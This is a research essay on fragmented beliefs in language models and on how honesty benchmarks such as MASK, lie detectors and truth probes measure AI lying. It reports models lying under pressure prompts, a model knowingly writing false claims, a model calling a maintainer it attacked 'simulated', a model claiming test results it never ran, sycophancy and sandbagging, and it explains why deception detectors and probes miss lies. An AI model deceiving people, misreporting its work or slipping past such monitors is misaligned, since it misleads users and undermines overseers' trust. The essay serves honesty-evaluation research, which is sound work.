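When Lewis noticed that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted, he settled on one view. The last method in the table gives a model the chance to do the same. It can work only if the model notices the conflict, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory descriptions of where imaginary places were and asked them either to infer a direction or to point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek R1 in 58%, and o4-mini in 99%. The experimenters supplied these contradictions, so the test did not measure whether models notice conflicts among their own answers.

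In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues asked chatbots questions such as whether someone who becomes able to sing well by artificial means, without any training, knows how to sing well. Microsoft's Copilot answered yes all five times in English and no all five times in Japanese. The researchers then told each chatbot that it had answered differently in other chats and asked, "What is your real answer?"

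When a chatbot had given conflicting answers to the same question in the same language, it never stood by both. ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves, but not always in the same direction. When the conflict was between languages, Copilot also admitted the inconsistency, but how it resolved the conflict varied between conversations. The study was small and the chatbots are now old, but it shows that researchers who obtain a "real answer" this way also need to measure how much that answer varies when they repeat the procedure.

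Copilot may also have had nothing to correct. In the survey, 79% of English speakers thought the singer had the knowledge, but only 17% of Japanese speakers did. If the two languages have different concepts of knowing how, both of Copilot's answers were right, and pointing out the difference led it to abandon a correct one. Gemini three times defended giving different answers in the two languages, though its reasons were not very consistent.

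Even a stable reconciliation is hard to interpret because, as *Position Matters More Than Channel* notes, showing a model its earlier answer adds three things at once: the answer, the argument for it, and the information that the model gave it. The paper's experiment separates them by presenting the same text either as the model's own turn or as a quotation from someone else. Attribution can affect the answer, since models in *Who Flips?* gave up right answers more readily when told that the opposing argument was their own.

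A careful test would show the model its conflicting answers in both orders, with and without naming their source. It would also include a control that attributes to the model an answer it never gave. If the model switches to the invented answer as readily as to a real one, its final view reflects deference to the prompt more than an effort to combine fragmented beliefs.

Other methods try to get more from conflicting answers than a vote would. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to read several candidate solutions and combine them, which can recover a right answer that only a minority of attempts reached. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate program to resolve the conflicts. In its example, a model agrees that giraffes give live birth and also that spiders do, and it is more confident about spiders. The program collects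 the model's reasons for and against each claim, along with its confidence in each one. It then removes the contradictions while overriding as little of that confidence as possible, which in this case means rejecting the claim about spiders.

This procedure raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing overall accuracy. However, the more consistent beliefs belong to the model and the program together. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will still give the wrong answer if someone asks it directly about spiders.

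### Reading beliefs from activations without labels

Choosing among prompts would be unnecessary if researchers could find what a model believes without relying on its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do this that doesn't require anyone to know which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the model's activations once with "Yes" added and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations for each of the two words, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then trains the probe to make this quantity small across many questions:

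loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here *p*⁺ is the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and *p*⁻ is its probability for the "No" version. The first term penalizes the probe when the two don't add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since without it the probe could minimize the loss by always giving 0.5 to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

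Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained as accurate as before. CCS therefore seemed to let researchers identify what a model took to be true even when misleading context made its answers less accurate.

The first term of the CCS loss makes sense only if a model judges a statement and its negation by the same standard. If the two wordings lead the model to use different information, as they may have done in the moral dilemmas, a probe that accurately reads the model's states may give probabilities that don't add up to 1. CCS would then penalize that probe and favor a less accurate one that made the model look coherent.

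Requiring consistency also does not single out belief. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that a probe that detects any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. Suppose half the questions end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". A probe that gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question, has a loss of zero. When the researchers added these words at random to movie reviews, many CCS probes learned to detect the word, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another test, the prompt contained the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion instead.

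Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) with each of the two terms in its loss removed in turn. On statements about cities, CCS was 99% accurate with both terms, 98% with only the confidence term and 70% with only the consistency term. They explain that the confidence term pushes the probe toward whatever varies most in the activations, which in simple datasets is often truth.

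More recent methods share this weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. It did no better than guessing when the hidden standard was that good poems mention the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on political claims in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When the prompt asked whether the claims were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political values as about solutions to math problems, so they would not have revealed that the model lacked a settled view.

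These methods also require researchers to choose a condition. Farquhar and colleagues found that the results changed with unimportant details of the prompt, and they saw no principled reason to prefer one prompt over another.

### Why consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Some researchers measure how much a model's answers depend on context, while others try to reduce that dependence. *Framing Matters* (2026) does both. It found that models changed 28.6% of their decisions when the same facts were framed differently, then adjusted the models' activations to make such changes rarer. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) trains models to give the same answers in different languages. One version rewards answers that are likely in English, and another rewards answers that are likely across all the languages.

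A low rate of disagreement after such training describes the altered model. It doesn't show that the original model had one underlying belief, or that it held the surviving answer more firmly. If the training covered only certain languages or framings, disagreement may remain in others, so a researcher should test conditions the training didn't cover.

Agreement can also make errors more uniform. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Korean, and its errors in the two languages are unrelated. It is wrong in both languages on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of questions. If training makes every Korean answer match the English one, the model becomes fully consistent and its Korean accuracy rises to 60%. But it is now wrong in both languages on 40% of questions, and a user who checks an answer by asking again in the other language won't catch these errors. Something similar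 happened when von Rad and colleagues matched OLMo's answers across languages. The small model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained also became more consistent, but its judgments did not improve.

Making answers cohere can still improve accuracy. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why models sometimes improve without outside feedback. Its methods look for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. This works when the model has already learned from pretraining approximately how the right answers fit together. If most of what it learned about a subject is wrong, choosing the most coherent set may preserve the errors and change the few answers that were right.

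## What fragmented belief means for honesty evaluations

If a shop assistant tells you that the shop closes at six when it closes at five, they have either made a mistake or lied, depending on what they believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to believe it. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". The definitions differ only when a speaker tries to deceive someone with a statement that turns out to be true, which is a lie under the first definition but not the second.

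The speaker has to hold the belief at the time of speaking. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. You can sensibly say, though, that it rained yesterday and that you didn't believe it then. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation of Moore's paradox. People who assert something present themselves as believing it at that moment, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half conveyed.

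Evaluators usually try to find out what a language model believes by asking it in a different conversation from the one in which it may have lied. If the model's beliefs vary with context, its answer may reflect what it believes in the second conversation rather than what it believed when it made the original statement.

### How the MASK benchmark measures lying

MASK is a set of 1,500 test examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps.

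1. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in a neutral setting, where the system message says only that it is a helpful assistant.
2. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If any of the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the claim.
3. In a separate conversation, they give the model a pressure prompt, which creates a reason to say something false. It might make the model a company's spokesperson or ask it to continue a misleading article.
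4. Another model works out what each answer implies about the claim, and software compares the results. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral ones, it counts as a lie. A noncommittal answer counts as an evasion.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lied. Under these rules, a model can't lie about a claim if it has no belief about it, so such examples raise its score. In 274 of the public examples, the pressure prompt contains the relevant fact, and the researchers skip the neutral questions.

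The table shows results for four of the models Ren and colleagues tested. For the last column, they ran each pressure prompt ten times.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 35.8% |

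Some later models score much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an honesty score of 72.3% without thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% with thinking. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. But progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model has a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports similarly uneven results across companies. Of seven newer models, two were far more honest than their size would predict, while most of the others continued the older pattern in which larger models lie more.

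Companies also use these scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that people would use the model mainly for programming.

### One contradiction scored four ways

Suppose a model consistently says in a neutral setting that vitamin C doesn't stop most people from catching colds. In another conversation, the system message makes it a sales assistant for a supplement company, promises a bonus for every sale and mentions a company trial in which the vitamin C tablets worked. A customer asks whether the tablets will stop her from catching colds, and the model says they will.

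A comparison of the two answers would score this as a lie. The model may have been using its medical knowledge and said the opposite to earn the bonus. But its training text also contains a great deal of supplement advertising, and the sales setting may have led it to use that information instead of the medical information. In that case, the model told the customer what it believed in that setting. The trial may also have changed the model's belief. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude prompts that present new evidence because such prompts can have this effect. Or the model may have been writing lines for a character, assuming the reader knew it was fiction.

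A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one part of the situation at a time and checking whether the model still treats the tablets as preventing colds.

| Explanation | Same role, no bonus | Deciding how to protect the company's own staff from colds | New conversation with the trial but no sales role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | No | No |
| Switch of fragment | Yes | Yes | No |
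| Change of mind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | No |

The model makes the decision about the staff in the original conversation, with the sales role and the trial still in context. A yes is good evidence that the model wasn't lying, but a no is weaker evidence that it was, because the new task might prompt the model to use the medical information again. If a belief fragment is responsible, the model's other answers in the sales role, such as those about doses and who benefits, should also fit the advertising.

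None of these tests identifies role-play, since a model playing a dishonest salesman will do whatever a dishonest salesman would. Researchers need evidence about whether the model thinks its audience knows it is playing a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found such evidence in MASK. In one pressure prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When they asked the model who had probably written various MASK prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. These questions may have made the model suspicious of prompts it would otherwise have treated as real, but it described its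 posture without being asked any such question.

Role-play is a better excuse in the president's case than in the customer's. Companies use language models as sales assistants, and a customer who asks about tablets has no reason to think the answer is fiction. A model that treats her question as role-play has still misled her, even if it didn't intend to.

The scoring also depends on who holds the beliefs. If beliefs belong to personas, the neutral answer came from the helpful assistant and isn't evidence of what the sales assistant believes.

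### False accusations and false excuses

An evaluator who treats a fragmented model's false answer as a lie is likely to choose the wrong remedy, because the problem is that the model doesn't use its medical information in the conversations where customers need it. Penalizing it for lying might correct its answers to the sales prompts used in training but leave it relying on the advertising in other settings. The false answer is still unacceptable if it isn't a lie, since the customer has bought useless tablets either way. An evaluation should therefore count false answers separately from lies.

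The opposite error is to excuse a lie as a local belief. An evaluator can always do this by supposing that a fragment becomes active exactly when lying is advantageous. Norby's objection applies here, because a fragment inferred only from the false answer can't explain that answer. The local-belief explanation needs independent evidence, such as a triggering cue specified in advance or a set of related answers that fit the supposed belief.

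Fragmented belief does not excuse some of Mythos 5.1's false answers, because the model was using the true information in the same conversation. When the system message steered it that way, the model was more willing than its predecessors to write that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. According to Anthropic, the model recognized in its thinking that the claim was false, but complied partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm". It is less clear that all these answers were lies, because someone who asks for an essay about aliens and pyramids may have no intention of believing it.

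A model can also form a belief because it is convenient, as Mythos 5 may have done when it concluded that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated. A statement based on such a belief isn't a lie under either definition, but an evaluator shouldn't treat it as an innocent mistake. Anthropic scores motivated reasoning separately from dishonesty, so these cases don't have to be classified as either lies or innocent mistakes.

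### How unstable beliefs affect the measured lying rate

MASK asks three neutral questions to exclude claims on which a model has no settled view, but they exclude only some of these claims. Suppose a model answers yes to a neutral question 80% of the time and no otherwise. Its three answers will all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). When they do, its next answer will contradict them about 21% of the time even if pressure has no effect on the model, and MASK will count that as a lie. The two related questions should catch some of these cases.

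Asking more neutral questions would help with noise but would not help detect fragmentation. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public version of the test, lets users change the number of neutral questions from the default of three. With ten, the model in this example would pass only 11% of the time. But a model that gives the medical answer 99% of the time in a neutral setting and the advertising answer 99% of the time as a sales assistant will nearly always pass, because all the neutral questions sample the same row of its access table.

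How an evaluation treats claims that fail the check also matters. In the invented example below, two models each respond to 1,000 claims, and when a model has no stable belief about a claim, its answer under pressure contradicts its most common neutral answer half the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a stable belief | 900 | 500 |
| Lies about those claims | 270 | 200 |
| Lying rate over all 1,000 claims | 27% | 20% |
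| Lying rate over claims with a stable belief | 30% | 40% |
| Lying rate if the most common neutral answer always counts as the belief | 32% | 45% |

B looks more honest than A if researchers count claims without a stable belief as non-lies, and less honest if they drop those claims. The lie rate over all claims measures how often a model lies in the whole test, while the rate over claims with a stable belief measures how often it contradicts what it believes, which is closer to what people mean by honesty. But dropping claims means that each model is tested on a different set, probably the facts it knows best. Researchers could test both models on the same claims by using only those about which both have stable beliefs.

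The same reversal could occur with real models. Llama 3.2 1B lied on 13.1% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, so Llama appears to be about half as dishonest. But Llama was explicitly honest on only 13.9%. Of the examples where each model had a belief and committed to an answer, Llama lied on 13.1/27.0 = 48.5% and Claude on 26.6/74.2 = 35.8%. These rates exclude evasions as well as examples where the model had no belief. If we excluded only the examples without a belief, Llama's rate would be between 13.1% and 48.5%, and Claude's between 26.6% and 35.8%.

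Ren and colleagues checked how much this affected their main finding, that models trained with more computing power lie more. The relationship weakened when they removed examples without a stable belief, and it disappeared in the version that ran each pressure prompt ten times. Small models therefore seemed more honest partly because they had fewer beliefs to contradict. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise a model's score, and reports that evasions and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of responses on its leaderboard.

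### Why lie detectors are hard to test

A lie detector for language models might be a probe, or another model that reads the conversation. To test one, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples. The label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which are difficult to establish at best and may not be definite in current models.

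Honesty is hard to evaluate partly because behavior can mislead without any plan behind it. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation seems more likely. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without trying to deceive her.

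Context can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in the system message that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They had planned to use this as an example of lying about one's identity, but Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. In contrast, after MASK prompts, the sentence "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always worked. They conclude that the message had probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which they take as reason to reject the explanation that it was merely obeying an instruction. This is reasonable evidence against simple obedience, but it doesn't show that a separate fragment of belief came into use, because developers know which model they are running and Gemini therefore had good reason to believe the message.

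A third example was supposed to show a model lying for a good cause. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter. It then added that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which a speaker who wanted to deceive would have hidden.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) met these difficulties on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including MASK prompts, flattery of users and deliberate underperformance. They labeled the examples with simple rules, such as whether an answer changed after a user expressed an opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels using the full record and changed about a quarter of them. In some of these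 cases, the answer had changed at random and happened to move toward the user's view.

They then trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies. On kinds of lie included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained models. One explanation they offer is that some of the labels were still wrong. A model playing a company spokesperson might hold different beliefs while playing the part, and a detector trained on such examples would learn to recognize a change of context. That would explain why training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. But even a perfectly labeled set could teach a detector superficial features of each setting, which would also explain the result.

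Truth probes have the same problem. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary statements barely detected sycophantic answers, some of which may not have been lies. If a company monitored its chatbot with such a probe and it raised no alarms, the company could not tell whether the chatbot was honest or the probe had missed real lies. Researchers first need examples in which they have established, by other means, that the model was still using the right answer internally when it gave the wrong one.

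### Finding out what a model believed when it spoke

The most direct remedy is to ask the model what it believes in the same conversation where it made the statement. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, following each answer with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie, for example by taking the model out of its role. Among the cases that MASK had labelled as honest or as lies, GPT-4o's answers about whether it had lied matched the label 83.6% of the time. A model that always said it had lied would have matched fewer labels, because the comparison included honest answers.

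This is good evidence that many of GPT-4o's false answers were not sincere. However, the follow-up question may have prompted GPT-4o to recall the true information, in which case it judged its earlier answer by a belief it didn't hold when it gave that answer. Questioning is also least reliable for a model determined to keep up a lie, as Smith and colleagues point out, so a denial is weaker evidence than a confession.

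A model may also answer "Did you lie?" without examining its own state. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked about another AI's transcript than when asked about themselves. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B, had an AUROC of up to 0.99. But the judge that labeled the lies was instructed to look for conflicts with the evidence and not to consider intent. A careful reader can find such conflicts without knowing what the speaker believed.

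Experiments on Moore's paradox give another reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether it made sense for someone called Robin to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models mostly recognized that this was odd. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, they accepted the sentence more often, by 53 percentage points with thinking and 40 without. The models can evidently distinguish asserting something from reciting it, and the same distinction separates lying from acting.

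When the same models chose what Robin could say, they had her assert what she believed, even when it went against her evidence. But when they had to infer her state of mind from her words, they did not reason from the rule that speakers should believe what they assert. Their thinking suggested that they were recalling facts about the paradox, and several often mentioned Moore by name. Knowing the rule is thus different from using it to work out what a speaker believes. The study concerned a fictional speaker, so it doesn't show whether models have the same trouble when they judge their own statements.

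Reading the model's thinking avoids the need for a follow-up question. If the sales assistant writes in its thinking that vitamin C won't help and then tells the customer it will, it was using the medical information. If its thinking mentions only the advertising, it could have switched fragments, but it could also have lied without acknowledging the lie in its thinking. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who label deception only from the thinking will count every lie of this second kind as honest. The problem may grow, since Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what its thinking contains.

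Internal readings can sometimes fill the gap. In one chat, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one of its two strategies for a computer game "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it could not run anything. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and the description at that point was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The case is unusually clear because the relevant fact concerned the conversation itself, so the model had no second body of information about the world to draw on. The tool may still have picked up information in the activations that played no part in the answer.

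Varying the incentive alone gives evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account. The researcher keeps the sales role, the trial and the customer's question the same, and changes only whether a sale earns a bonus. Suppose the model recommends the tablets in 70 of 100 conversations with the bonus and in 15 of 100 without it. That difference is much larger than noise, and the facts about vitamin C are the same in both cases. But the word "bonus" might itself prompt the model to draw on advertising. To test this, the researcher could keep the word and reverse the incentive by paying the bonus for accurate advice. A model that was lying for the reward should now give the medical answer, while one that was responding to the word should still recommend the tablets. The researcher could also make the customer a pharmacist, because a model that adapts its answer to what the listener can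 check is more likely to be planning its deception.

As designed, MASK changes the role, the topic's framing and the incentive together, so it can't separate their effects. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results from a version that tries to improve the scoring by no longer counting obvious role-play as lying. In this version, the dishonesty rate is 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. The change should reduce the number of answers wrongly scored as lies, but it could also miss lies told in character. The card gives only the corrected rates, so readers can't tell how many answers were reclassified.

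Reporting the outcomes separately would make such choices visible. "No stable belief" should be a separate category from evasion, because a model that avoids a question may be able to answer it correctly. The category should also include models whose answers are steady in the neutral setting but vary across other settings where they have no incentive to mislead. Contradictions could then be split into two groups, according to whether there is evidence that the model was using the true information when it answered. In the vitamin C case, a model that recommends the tablets only when a sale earns it a bonus would go in the group with such evidence. A model that recommends them to both customers and staff, with or without a bonus, would go in the other group, for false answers that have not been shown to be lies.
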